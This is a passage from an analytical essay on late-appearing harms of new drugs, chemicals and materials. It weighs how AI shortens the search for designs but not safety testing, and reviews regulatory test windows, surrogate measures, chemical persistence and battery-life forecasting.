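Only saccharin and irradiation involved restrictions on a product. The other two were programmes to do more of something, and the swine flu campaign expanded rapidly. The government vaccinated about 40 million people and suspended the campaign after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there had been 107 reported cases and six deaths.

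Hansen and Tickner's definition keeps their count of false alarms low, because it requires much stronger evidence to call an alarm false than to call it undecided. For a slow harm, that evidence may take decades to gather. Their example of an undecided case is mobile phones and brain cancer, where too few people had used phones for more than ten years. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization concluded that phones probably don't cause brain cancer. If every undecided alarm also turned out to be false, the total would be about 33 of the 88 alarms, more than a third.

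They also leave out alarms that did damage without leading to any regulation. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after a small 1998 study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

Critics of precaution, among them the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the policy analyst John Graham, argue that restricting products deprives people of their benefits. Graham says that caution about nuclear power after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident left the United States more dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that orders for new plants had already collapsed for economic reasons, with only 11 between 1975 and 1978. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to precaution largely to vested interests and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence, but this is a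 claim about the critics' motives and does not address their argument.

The critics have a point about evidence. People who die because a useful product came late are even harder to count than people whom a product slowly harms, and no list of disasters includes them. But people have also used the critics' argument to defend dangerous products. In 1967 *The Lancet* wrote that asbestos "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". Asbestos did prevent deaths from fire, but many American oil refineries had already used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s.

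### What the surveys can't estimate

About one new American drug in five gains a boxed warning or leaves the market within 25 years. In surveys of drugs, detected harms typically took from a few years to about twelve to surface, depending on what researchers counted and how long they watched. For chemicals and materials there are only individual histories, in which the disease alone often took 20 to 40 years to develop.

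Nobody can estimate the share of all inventions that carry a delayed harm. American companies make, process or import more than 42,000 chemicals, according to *Substitution of Hazardous Chemicals* (2024), a briefing from GAO, the auditor for Congress. Researchers have spent decades studying only a few of them, and even long study may not settle whether a chemical is safe. Decades of research on bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, have produced no consensus on whether it is safe at the levels people ordinarily take in. Some companies have replaced it with chemically similar substances whose risks are less well known.

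Even a complete list of products would not show how common late harms are. Suppose researchers find a late harm in 3 products out of 100. If they detect three-quarters of such harms, the true number is 4. If they detect a tenth, it is 30. They cannot tell which without knowing how many harms they missed, and they are most likely to miss the slowest ones. A guess such as one harmful design in a hundred may be far too high or far too low, and we cannot correct it from any of these surveys.

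## What AI speeds up in invention, and what still takes years

We can't tell from surveys of past products how many inventions carry a slow harm, but we can measure how fast new inventions arrive. An invention goes through roughly five stages on its way to wide use. Developers search for a design, make a first sample (synthesis), run short tests for obvious faults, run longer tests to see how it holds up, and sell it widely (rollout). AI has clearly shortened the search. There is much less evidence that it has shortened the later stages, and late harms show up only in the last two.

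### Three days in 1928, 200 hours in 2025

In May 2025 Microsoft announced that its researchers had used AI and computer simulations to find a new coolant for data centres in about 200 hours. The liquid had to be suitable for submerging servers and free of PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that governments are moving to restrict. The researchers screened hundreds of thousands of candidates, according to VentureBeat. Microsoft estimates in *Transforming R&D with agentic AI* (2025) that the work would otherwise have taken months, if not years. No one has reported running the same search without AI for comparison.

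Thomas Midgley reported that he needed only three days to find a new refrigerant after Frigidaire's chief engineer asked for one, according to Hamilton (1997) in *CFC development*, an internet post that summarises Midgley's papers. But his boss, Charles Kettering, recalls in his *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr* that the team searched for an antiknock additive for three years after the First World War before it found tetraethyl lead. Compounds of iodine, arsenic, selenium, tellurium and several other elements also stopped the knock, but each had some drawback. After finding tetraethyl lead, the team spent about three more years making it work properly in engines.

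Search has therefore not always been the slow stage. Midgley could narrow the choice of refrigerant with the periodic table and a few simple requirements, but for the antiknock additive he had to try one substance after another. AI should help most with this kind of trial and error, and make three-day discoveries much more common.

Microsoft's researchers excluded PFAS because people had learned over decades the harm those chemicals do. Midgley excluded flammable and poisonous gases because their dangers were also known. However many candidates a search covers, it can screen only for harms that somebody has thought to list.

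After the search, Microsoft took just under four months to make the coolant, up to fourteen times as long as it took to find it. The company then tested some of the coolant's main properties, which matched the predictions, and described the project as "only an experiment". A later Microsoft post still described the coolant as a prototype. It has not been rolled out, and Microsoft said in an account of a study of cooling methods that it was not using immersion cooling in its data centres. The same study estimated that liquid cooling, including immersion, would cut greenhouse gas emissions over a system's whole life by 15 to 21 per cent compared with air cooling, so waiting for a safe coolant also delays a cut in emissions.

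Other companies can now try the same approach. Paoli (2026) reports in *Microsoft Discovery Platform Brings Agentic AI to Scientific Research* that by June 2026 Microsoft had put its research software on general sale, and the chemical company Syensqo was using AI agents in its work on heat-transfer fluids for chip factories.

### An AI-designed drug still needs years of trials

Rentosertib is probably the best-documented drug that AI helped to invent. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Researchers at Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose a protein to block, TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. They went from choosing the protein to naming a candidate drug in roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and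 clinical models*.

Insilico Medicine (2026) says it now reaches this point in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. It also says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project, so AI appears to save some synthesis too. These are the company's figures about its own product, but they are plausible, and a saving of one to three years is large.

The trials in people have gone at a more ordinary pace. Insilico announced the candidate in early 2021 and first gave it to 78 healthy volunteers in a safety trial. A phase IIa trial at 22 sites in China then randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20 millilitres. In July 2026, more than five years after it named the candidate, Insilico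 announced the start of a phase III trial that will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks.

About 53 patients received rentosertib in the phase IIa trial. Doctors saw rare liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18 on the frequency of a side effect that none of the patients had. That bound covers only the first 12 weeks. A 12-week trial of fialuridine would have ended about a week before the first patient went into hospital, although doctors would already have seen patients getting worse. If half the patients in the new rentosertib trial receive the drug and none of them has a given side effect, the upper bound for the first year would be about 1 in 53.

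For a disease this deadly, a one-year trial is reasonable, because few patients will live long enough to suffer a harm that takes twenty years to appear. But Insilico chose TNIK partly because it also seems to play a role in ageing. The company says its laboratory findings do not make rentosertib an anti-ageing treatment. If a drug like this were sold to healthy people of 50, they might take it for decades, and the 52-week trial would reveal very little about their risk.

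Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to that situation, because psoriasis lasts for decades and rarely kills. BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off* (2025) calls it an AI-designed molecule, though its inventors also relied heavily on physics simulations. Takeda bought the drug at the end of 2022 and tested it in two phase III trials with more than 1,800 adults. Dermatology Times reports results up to week 60. In July 2026 Takeda was still preparing its application to the FDA. Serious adverse events affected 3 per cent of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5 per cent on an older drug and less than 1 per cent on placebo, according to AJMC (2026). Placebo groups in psoriasis trials usually switch to a real drug after a few months, so part of the gap may come from the shorter time patients were observed on placebo.

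Zasocitinib blocks an enzyme called TYK2, which belongs to the JAK family. Tofacitinib, which blocks other members of the family, went on sale in the United States in 2012 for rheumatoid arthritis. In 2021 the FDA strengthened tofacitinib's boxed warning to cover heart attacks and strokes, after a trial that had followed patients for about four years. Zasocitinib's designers made it very selective for TYK2 to avoid such effects. They may well have succeeded, but 60-week trials are too short to confirm it.

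Investors are putting most of their new money into the fast stage. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, had raised at least $7.7 billion by November 2026 without starting a human trial, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

Faster discovery alone shortens drug development only a little. Anthropic, an AI company, said in 2026 that its new model could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. According to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026), clinical trials take about a decade. If discovery takes three years and trials take ten, a tenfold speed-up of discovery cuts the total from 13 years to 10.3, or by about a fifth.

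The number of candidates can grow much more than that, because a company that finds drugs quickly can find many at once. Insilico has named 31 candidates, 13 of them cleared for human trials. For late harms, this growth matters more than the 2.7 years saved on any one drug.

### What regulators ask about a new chemical

Most new chemicals never go through anything like a drug trial. In the United States, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new industrial chemical. The EPA has that long, or up to 180 days if it extends the review, to decide whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk. A company that makes no more than 10 tonnes a year can apply for an exemption, which the EPA reviews in 30 days.

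The company must submit any safety data it already has, but the law does not require it to run toxicity tests beforehand. In 2005 the GAO reported an EPA estimate that only about 15 per cent of these notices included health or safety test data. When test data are missing, EPA staff compare the chemical with similar ones and use computer models. They can also restrict its use or order tests.

Officials spend the 90 days reading the notice, and nobody observes the chemical during that time. If the notice contains no test results, the chemical has had almost no testing before sale, apart from whatever the company has learned by handling it.

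The European Union asks for more data as a company makes or imports more of a chemical each year:

- From 1 tonne, the company needs basic information, such as whether the chemical irritates skin or causes mutations in bacteria.
- From 10 tonnes, it normally needs a 28-day study in rats.
- From 100 tonnes, it normally needs a 90-day study in rats and a study of effects on unborn young.
- From 1,000 tonnes, it may also need a cancer study, which usually lasts two years, if people have wide or long exposure and earlier tests gave grounds for suspicion.

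This system gives far more protection than a review without data, because it requires the most data on the chemicals that most people will meet. But its tests are short. The standard study lasts 90 days, about a tenth of a rat's natural life, and uses 20 rats at each dose. If none of the 20 develops a certain tumour, the 95 per cent upper bound on the tumour's rate is 14 per cent. Toxicologists make up for the small groups by giving doses far above what people receive, which can reveal weak poisons but does little to reveal harms that begin in old age.

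European rules also require companies to get approval before starting the longer animal studies, to avoid unnecessary tests on animals. Companies can keep selling while they wait, so a chemical whose sales grow quickly may pass 100 tonnes a year well before the 90-day results exist.

Rat studies would not reveal damage to the ozone layer, but the European rules also call for data from companies on how chemicals break down, and those data might have drawn attention to CFC-12.

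### Faster reviews

American regulators have been trying to shorten their reviews. In June 2025 the FDA launched a voucher programme that promised decisions in one to two months on drugs that served national priorities. The standard review takes 10 to 12 months (Psychiatric Times, *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*, 2026). Companies won vouchers for 22 drugs, and the FDA has approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have (Wingrove and Abutaleb, *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat*, 2026).

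In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had quietly shelved its commissioner voucher programme. Companies could still apply, but their applications did not advance, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. An FDA spokesperson said the pilot was still under way.

Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA office that reviews new drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Peter Lurie, another former FDA official, said the programme put consumers' safety at risk.

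Eight months alone makes little difference to late harms. In the 2017 survey of new American drugs, the median time to the first safety event was 4.2 years, so most of these events would have come after approval anyway. The greater danger of a rushed review is that reviewers may miss a hint already in the data, such as the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial of rofecoxib.

The EPA has moved in the same direction. In May 2025 it said it would put about 130 more staff on its overdue reviews, including those of more than 500 new chemicals. In September 2025 it said it would give priority to new chemicals for data centres. A coolant like Microsoft's could qualify, and the EPA would review it with whatever safety data the company had.

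### Testing windows beside past delays

The table compares the time it takes to find a design with the time people spend testing it and the delays in past cases.

| Type of design | Time to find it | Testing window now usual or required | Delays in past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for long-term use | 2.5 to 4 years, or 12 to 18 months with AI | Six months for 300 to 600 people and a year for 100 | Rofecoxib withdrawn after 5 years; cancers up to 10 years after eli-cel; about 20 years for diethylstilbestrol |
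| Industrial chemicals | Days to years; 200 hours for Microsoft's coolant | US: 90-day review, often without toxicity data. EU: 28-day or 90-day animal studies above 10 or 100 tonnes | PCBs found in wildlife after 37 years; children's IQ linked to lead 56 years after leaded petrol went on sale |
| Structural materials | Usually years; no good figure for AI yet | About six weeks of heat and damp for solar panels; about a year under pressure for gas pipe | Solar backsheets cracked after 4 to 7 years; the Waterloo gas pipe failed after 24; aerated concrete planks after decades |
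| Substances that reach the whole atmosphere | Three days for CFC-12 | No physical test; chemists calculate the effect | Warning about CFCs 44 years after their public demonstration; ozone hole reported after 55 |

Materials tests speed up wear, so they simulate a longer period of use than their testing windows suggest. The last column combines the time before harm occurs with the time taken to detect it, and it lists only well-known failures.

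AI has so far changed the second column much more than the others. In each row, even before anyone used AI to invent things, the testing period was far shorter than the longest delays before harm appeared, so slow invention did not protect people from late harms. Slow invention did have one accidental benefit, since a design was often used for years before anyone copied it.

Suppose a flaw takes 12 years to show up and each new version of a product inherits it. A company that releases a new version every six years will have released about two flawed successors by then, while one that releases a new version every year will have released about 12. Companies that replaced bisphenol A with similar chemicals have already run into a version of this problem. But faster invention could also help, because companies could find a safe replacement sooner once someone had identified the flaw.

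There is little evidence that AI speeds up the development of structural materials beyond the search for candidates. The US government estimated in 2011 that new materials typically take 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use. Researchers at Microsoft and an American national laboratory have used AI to find a candidate battery electrolyte that needs 70 per cent less lithium. This is useful, but a battery maker would still have to charge and discharge cells for months or years to find out how they age.

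### Can better designs make trials shorter?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He listed scarce data, human rules, and the time that cells and animals take to respond among the limits on AI, but he expected very capable AI to find ways around many of these limits. He also argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, completed the process in less than a year.

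In a later interview he went further and guessed that trials might take about a year. Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Hospitals still have to recruit patients, whose bodies need time to respond to a drug and develop side effects.

Her best evidence that better drug candidates don't make trials quick comes from osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs in a rat model that predicts human results unusually well, and 83.7 per cent of phase III trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent for all diseases. But the trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough patients to break a bone. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage trials.

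Amodei is right that it takes less time to prove a drug works when its effect is strong. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But a smaller trial also gives less evidence about harm. If a trial has 75 patients on the drug instead of 300, and none of them has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its rate by the rule of three is 4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. And if researchers stop early because the benefit is obvious, they learn less about harms that appear months or years later. More effective drugs would therefore have weaker safety evidence, unless regulators asked companies to keep following patients after the benefit was clear.

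The same problem affects Teslo's remedy. She wants regulators to accept more surrogate measures, such as bone density instead of fractures, and describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted. Surrogates would get useful drugs to patients sooner, but they would also replace trials lasting several years with shorter ones that are less likely to reveal slow side effects. Teslo mentions a 2015 study in which blood cancers, where regulators nearly always accept a quick measure, attracted 112 per cent more private research money than solid tumours. If that pattern holds, companies will use AI mainly on diseases where they can finish testing quickly.

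Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, suggest in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* that regulators should state what uncertainty they want to resolve whenever they demand evidence. Laboratory analysis may be enough for a close copy of an approved drug, but only a trial can show whether a drug with an untested target helps patients. This rule seems sensible, though it works less well for late harms, because regulators often can't name the harm they should look for. Epstein and Niazi also want monitoring to continue after approval.

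Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect real-world constraints to slow progress much more. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the products people build with them and the spread of those products, which they expect to take decades. Developers can learn only as fast as they get feedback from real use, and where mistakes have serious consequences, users and regulators insist on reliability first. Self-driving cars, for example, needed many years of road testing before companies could offer rides to the public.

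Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the spread of AI itself, and it applies less well to the things AI helps to invent. A firm can adopt a new refrigerant just by filling its machines with a different gas, while adopting AI may require it to retrain its staff and reorganise its work. Freon was on the market within a few years of Midgley's three-day search, and within five years manufacturers had sold more than 8 million refrigerators that used it, according to Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010). The constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow the adoption of drugs, which by law must go through trials, much more than that of a chemical that works in existing equipment and needs only a 90-day review.

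## Predicting slow harm instead of waiting for it

A 90-day review is too short to observe a chemical's slow damage, so regulators who want to prevent that damage have to predict it. Toxicologists dose rats for most of the animals' lives. Doctors measure something that shows up quickly and usually goes with a slow outcome. Chemists look for properties that have caused trouble before, and researchers now train computer models to forecast a product's lifespan from its first days of use. If these methods worked well enough, it would matter much less that some harms take decades to appear.

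### A lifetime in two years

Rats live for about two and a half years, so two years of daily doses cover most of a rat's adult life. Companies normally run a two-year study in rats to look for cancer before they sell a drug that patients will take for six months or more. To make up for the small groups of rats, they can set a top dose that exposes the animals to 25 times as much of the drug as patients receive.

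High doses can also cause tumours that people would never get, especially in the liver. Regulators therefore wanted to know whether they could use shorter tests to forecast the results of some two-year studies and skip those studies. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this in which companies submitted written forecasts for drugs whose rat studies were still running. Regulators from the United States, Europe, Japan, Canada and Switzerland judged the forecasts without knowing the company or drug, and later compared them with the results for 45 drugs.

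| Regulators' forecast | Drugs | Tumours in rats | No tumours | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer likely in people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Tumours in rats but not in people | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| No tumours in rats or people | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The regulators were good at recognising drugs that would not cause tumours, but when they expected tumours in rats alone, they were clearly right only 4 times out of 12. An earlier analysis of 289 drugs reported 98 per cent success in predicting which ones caused cancer in rats, but it used studies that had already finished.

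One drug in the bottom row, for heart disease, gave rats uterine cancer in its two-year study, at about twice the exposure expected in patients. Rats in the earlier six-month study had enlarged uteruses, but neither the company nor the regulators had taken that as a sign of cancer risk. Bourcier and colleagues calculate that companies could have skipped 12 of the 45 two-year rat studies, or 27 per cent, because in those cases every regulator agreed with the company that the study would add nothing. The heart drug's study appears to be one of those 12. Nobody yet knows whether the drug causes uterine cancer in women, but the possible risk came to light only because of the two-year study.

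Rat studies can also miss a risk to people. An arthritis drug in the same group caused no tumours in rats, although patients on related drugs that suppress the immune system had developed cancers. Several regulators thought rodent studies predicted that kind of cancer poorly.

In August 2022 the ICH, the body that sets common rules for drug testing, decided that companies could sometimes skip the rat study. EMA's *ICH guideline S1B(R1) on testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (2022), the European version, lists the evidence a company should weigh:

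- what is known about the drug's target in the body, including results from similar drugs
- whether the drug also acts on other targets
- changes in tissue after six months of dosing in rats
- signs of disturbed hormones
- damage to genes
- effects on the immune system

If this evidence shows whether the drug is likely to cause cancer in people, the company can ask its regulator to agree that a rat study would add nothing. If the evidence leaves real doubt, the company should run the rat study. Most companies still have to do a cancer study in mice, often a six-month one in animals with an added cancer gene. Regulators learned from a completed two-year study that an unexplained change in the weight of reproductive organs may be a warning. The guideline now treats it as one, so the next drug like the heart drug should get more attention.

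Laan (2023) notes in *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity* that companies generally have the necessary knowledge by the end of phase II, before their largest trials. The waiver therefore saves animals and money, and may also save time.

### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

A surrogate measure is a quick measurement used in place of a slow outcome. Survivors of a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and many expected them to save lives.

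The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs prevents deaths. Its researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned only the 1,727 whose extra beats had subsided to continue on a drug or switch to a placebo. By that surrogate measure, the treatment had worked in every patient they compared. The *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The drugs more than tripled the rate of deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular heartbeats, which they were supposed to prevent.

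The researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the end, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). A second trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, and also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that too many patients on moricizine died of heart problems in the first two weeks.

A drug can improve a surrogate measure and still do harm by another route. The harm in CAST was fast enough for an ordinary trial that counted deaths to reveal it within a year. If the deaths had begun after ten years, doctors would have kept seeing calmer heart traces until then.

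Surrogates sometimes work. In HIV, the amount of virus in the blood predicts well how long patients stay healthy, and researchers have strong evidence that bone density predicts fractures. But to validate a surrogate, researchers need finished trials that recorded both the quick measure and the slow outcome, so some trials still have to run until fractures occur. A surrogate validated for one drug may also fail for another that works differently.

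Surrogates can also give early warning of harm. Rofecoxib raised blood pressure within four weeks, and a regulator who had treated that as a sign of future heart attacks could have asked for a larger trial at once. But it is hard to choose the right measure in advance. The team that examined Ohio garage workers in 1925 counted specks in their red blood cells, which was a reasonable way to detect lead poisoning in adults but could not show whether lead would affect the IQ of children living beside the road.

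### Persistence as a warning sign

Regulators could also act without predicting a particular harm. Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* that regulators should restrict a chemical if it lasts long enough in the environment, even if nobody has shown that it is toxic. They leave the exact limit to regulators, but suggest that a chemical is highly persistent if its half-life, the time in which half of it breaks down, is longer than roughly six months.

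The case for predicting slow harm rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose factories release a chemical at a steady rate E, and a fixed share of it breaks down each day. The amount in the environment rises until the chemical breaks down as fast as it arrives. The amount then equals E × h / ln 2, where h is the half-life. If h is 2 days, the environment never holds more than about 3 days' worth of emissions. If h is 2,000 days (five and a half years), it eventually holds about 8 years' worth, provided nothing else removes the chemical.

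Cousins and colleagues put imaginary chemicals with these half-lives into a model of the world's air, surface ocean and topsoil, where some of each chemical also sank into deeper water and soil. The short-lived ones levelled off after 20 days, and the persistent ones took 33 to 48 years. When they compared two chemicals that bind strongly to soil, the persistent one reached 84,000 times the soil concentration of the short-lived one after ten years of equal emissions.

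In another run, emissions rose for ten years and then fell to zero over the next ten. The level of the short-lived chemical rose and fell with emissions. The persistent one kept building up for more than four years after emissions began to fall, and much of it remained long after they stopped. If doctors discover that a short-lived chemical is harmful, a ban ends the exposure within weeks, but with a persistent one, recovery may take longer than finding the harm did.

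A chemical's persistence is also much quicker to measure than most slow harms. After a month, hardly any of a chemical with a two-day half-life is left, while about 89 per cent of one with a six-month half-life remains. A laboratory can easily tell these apart, but a short test can't distinguish a half-life of ten years from one of a thousand.

A rule based on persistence would almost certainly have flagged CFC-12 in 1930, 44 years before anyone connected it with ozone depletion. Its makers sold it because it was unreactive, and a flask of the gas kept with air and water would have shown no change.

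A complete ban on CFCs in 1930 would also have done harm, since the alternative refrigerants were poisoning people in their kitchens. Cousins and colleagues would let a use of a persistent chemical continue, with measures to limit leaks, if health or safety depends on it and there is no adequate substitute. They would phase out other uses first. Refrigerators might well have qualified in 1930, but spray cans would not have. Applying this rule would have slowed the build-up considerably without a return to sulphur dioxide as a refrigerant.

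PFAS, the fluorinated chemicals in products such as non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam, are an even clearer case. Companies have made them since the late 1940s, and the chemicals either last indefinitely or break down into others that do. Researchers found signs of fluorinated chemicals in human blood in 1968 but did not study them on a large scale until the 2000s. Later studies found effects on the immune system, and some health agencies cut the level they considered safe by orders of magnitude.

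The companies knew early on that these chemicals were stable. An internal document from the 1980s at 3M, a leading manufacturer, called stability one of their most desirable properties, but warned that in the environment it "connotes 'persistence'", which could cause concern, especially in combination with other properties such as building up in living tissue. Regulators have mostly taken the same view. Cousins and colleagues point out that under European rules in 2019, a company had to estimate and limit emissions of a chemical that was very persistent and also accumulated in living things, but not of one that was only very persistent. They knew of no country that acted on persistence alone.

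In 2023 five European governments proposed restricting PFAS as a group, largely because the chemicals persist, but this came late for people already exposed. After 3M began phasing out one of the best-known PFAS in 2000, its levels in people's blood fell, but by 2019 Cousins and colleagues had found no clear decline in the environment or wildlife.

Cousins and colleagues chose their main examples (CFCs, PCBs and PFAS) from chemicals that turned out to be harmful, which weakens their argument. They conclude that other highly persistent chemicals are very likely to do some damage, but they don't count how many have been in use for decades without any known effect. The case for caution is stronger if it rests on recovery time, because even if only one persistent chemical in ten proved harmful, nobody could remove it from the environment.

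Persistence also does not predict most of the other harms in this history. DES and rofecoxib did their damage inside patients, and the model does not cover metals or minerals such as lead and asbestos.

### Forecasting a battery's life

Engineers have had more success with batteries. A lithium-ion battery loses a little capacity with each charge and discharge, and engineers usually call it worn out when it can hold only 80 per cent of its original charge. This can take thousands of cycles. In 2019 Kristen Severson and her colleagues ran 124 cells until they wore out, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. They then trained a model on data from the first 100 cycles, before most of the cells had lost any measurable capacity. It predicted their lifetimes with an average error of about 9 per cent, mainly from small changes in the shape of the voltage curve.

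Later work needs fewer cycles. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025) reports an average error of 9.1 per cent on 123 cells, using the equivalent of 50 full cycles. Its method estimates what is happening inside the cell from voltage data and bases the forecast on 28 physical features. In *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries*, Pregowska and Marynowicz (2026) find that forecasts become useful within the first 5 to 20 cycles. They focus on the "knee", the point where capacity starts to fall much faster. Gas pipe engineers missed a similar bend in the 1960s. The position of the knee had a correlation of up to 0.84 with the end of a battery's life, and even the strongest correlation leaves about 30 per cent of the variation unexplained.

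*Early Cycle Charge Trajectory Generative Prediction and Full Life Cycle Health Management* (2026) applies the idea to iron-chromium flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid. Its errors are below 1 per cent, but they are errors in predicted voltage and current, so they can't be compared with a 9 per cent error in lifetime. The researchers present the first cycles as a chance to diagnose a battery instead of a period of waiting.

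These results show that a slow failure can leave traces long before anyone would notice it in use, but they depend on conditions that few other slow harms meet. Researchers can wear out a battery cell in weeks or months, so they can collect data on hundreds of complete lifetimes. Even so, *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) describes the data as limited and states that differences in materials, manufacturing and use can greatly change both a battery's early behaviour and its lifetime.

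The models are also trained to predict only loss of capacity. A forecast that a cell will last 1,500 cycles gives no information about whether it will catch fire in its eighth year.

### Predicting poisons without animals

Drug regulators also hope to predict toxicity. The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025, aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. The agency would rely instead on human cells grown in the laboratory, simulations of how a drug moves through the body, and machine-learning models trained on compounds with known effects.

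The agency has good reasons to want better tests than animal studies. More than 90 per cent of drugs that look safe and effective in animals never win approval. TGN1412, an antibody that seemed safe in monkeys, caused a life-threatening immune reaction in its first human volunteers. In one validation study, a chip lined with human liver cells correctly identified 87 per cent of a set of drugs known to have injured patients' livers.

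But most of the tests ready for use detect fast harms. In June 2026 the EPA added 13 methods to its list of accepted alternatives for testing chemicals. The examples in National Law Review's *EPA Updates New Approach Methods to Replace Animal Testing for Chemical Assessments* (2026) cover eye damage, reactions to light and skin allergies, which all appear within hours or days. The EPA wants to end tests on mammals by 2035.

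Meanwhile, regulators are shortening some of the longer animal studies. The FDA plans to cut the routine six-month monkey study to three months for antibodies that raise no concern in a one-month study and in laboratory tests. Draft guidance from FDA (2026) would let companies replace some three-month monkey studies of cancer drugs with a review of existing evidence. In September 2026 the agency replaced the phrase "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The change takes effect in February 2027 unless serious objections lead the agency to withdraw it. It doesn't alter the standard of evidence or forbid animal studies, according to FDA (2026).

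National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) notes that the FDA still sees a role for animals when harm arises from organs affecting one another. The heart drug that gave rats uterine cancer may be an example, because regulators suspected a hormonal disturbance. A chip of heart or liver cells has no uterus, so it would not have shown this cancer. Shortening animal studies could therefore remove evidence about slow harms before anything has replaced it.

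The FDA has proposed a sensible check in which it may randomly assign new drugs to three or six months of animal testing, with or without AI, and compare the results. This could show whether three months with AI finds as much as six months without it, but none of the four groups would reveal a harm that takes ten years to develop. The agency also plans to track how many toxic effects are discovered only in patients or after a drug goes on sale. This is the right measure for slow harms, although it will take years to become informative.

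### The records arrive late

Each of these methods depends on earlier cases in which someone waited to see the harm. Regulators trust six-month rat studies because they can compare them with hundreds of completed two-year studies. Doctors trust a surrogate after long trials have confirmed that it predicts the outcome, and engineers train battery models on batteries that have already been run until they failed. To train a model on cancers that take 20 years to appear, researchers need data on products that people were already using 20 years ago, and those may have little in common with the ones on sale now.

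The records also err in a predictable direction, by listing harmful chemicals as safe. Suppose 1,000 chemicals have been on sale for ten years and 30 of them cause a cancer that usually takes 20 years to appear. Doctors have traced cases to 5 of the 30. A database would list the other 25 as safe, alongside the 970 that are, and a model trained on it would learn that chemicals like those 25 are harmless. If researchers checked the model against the same database, they would mark it correct each time it called one of the 25 safe. More data of the same age would not help. According to the FDA's plan, no comprehensive database of toxicity in animals and people exists yet. Building one would help considerably in predicting fast harms, but less in predicting slow ones.

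Slow harm can often be predicted because most new designs closely resemble old ones and the same mechanisms recur. An oven test works because heat speeds up many reactions in a known way. Chemists know how hard carbon-fluorine bonds are to break, so they can judge that a new fluorinated chemical will persist. European regulators already classify some chemicals as very persistent by comparing them with similar chemicals that have been tested.

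People who understand the mechanisms can predict a harm that nobody has seen. In 1974 Molina and Rowland used known reaction rates to predict ozone loss. They missed the effect of ice clouds, but their forecast was good enough to justify action.

The reply is weakest for designs without precedent. Of the 45 drugs in the rat study, 12 acted on targets that no earlier drug had used. Regulators agreed unanimously to skip the two-year study for 2 of these 12, compared with 10 of the other 33. The numbers are too small to prove a difference, but they fit Bourcier and colleagues' statement that they relied heavily on experience with similar drugs. For a new target, the guideline requires extra evidence to make up for the lack of that experience.

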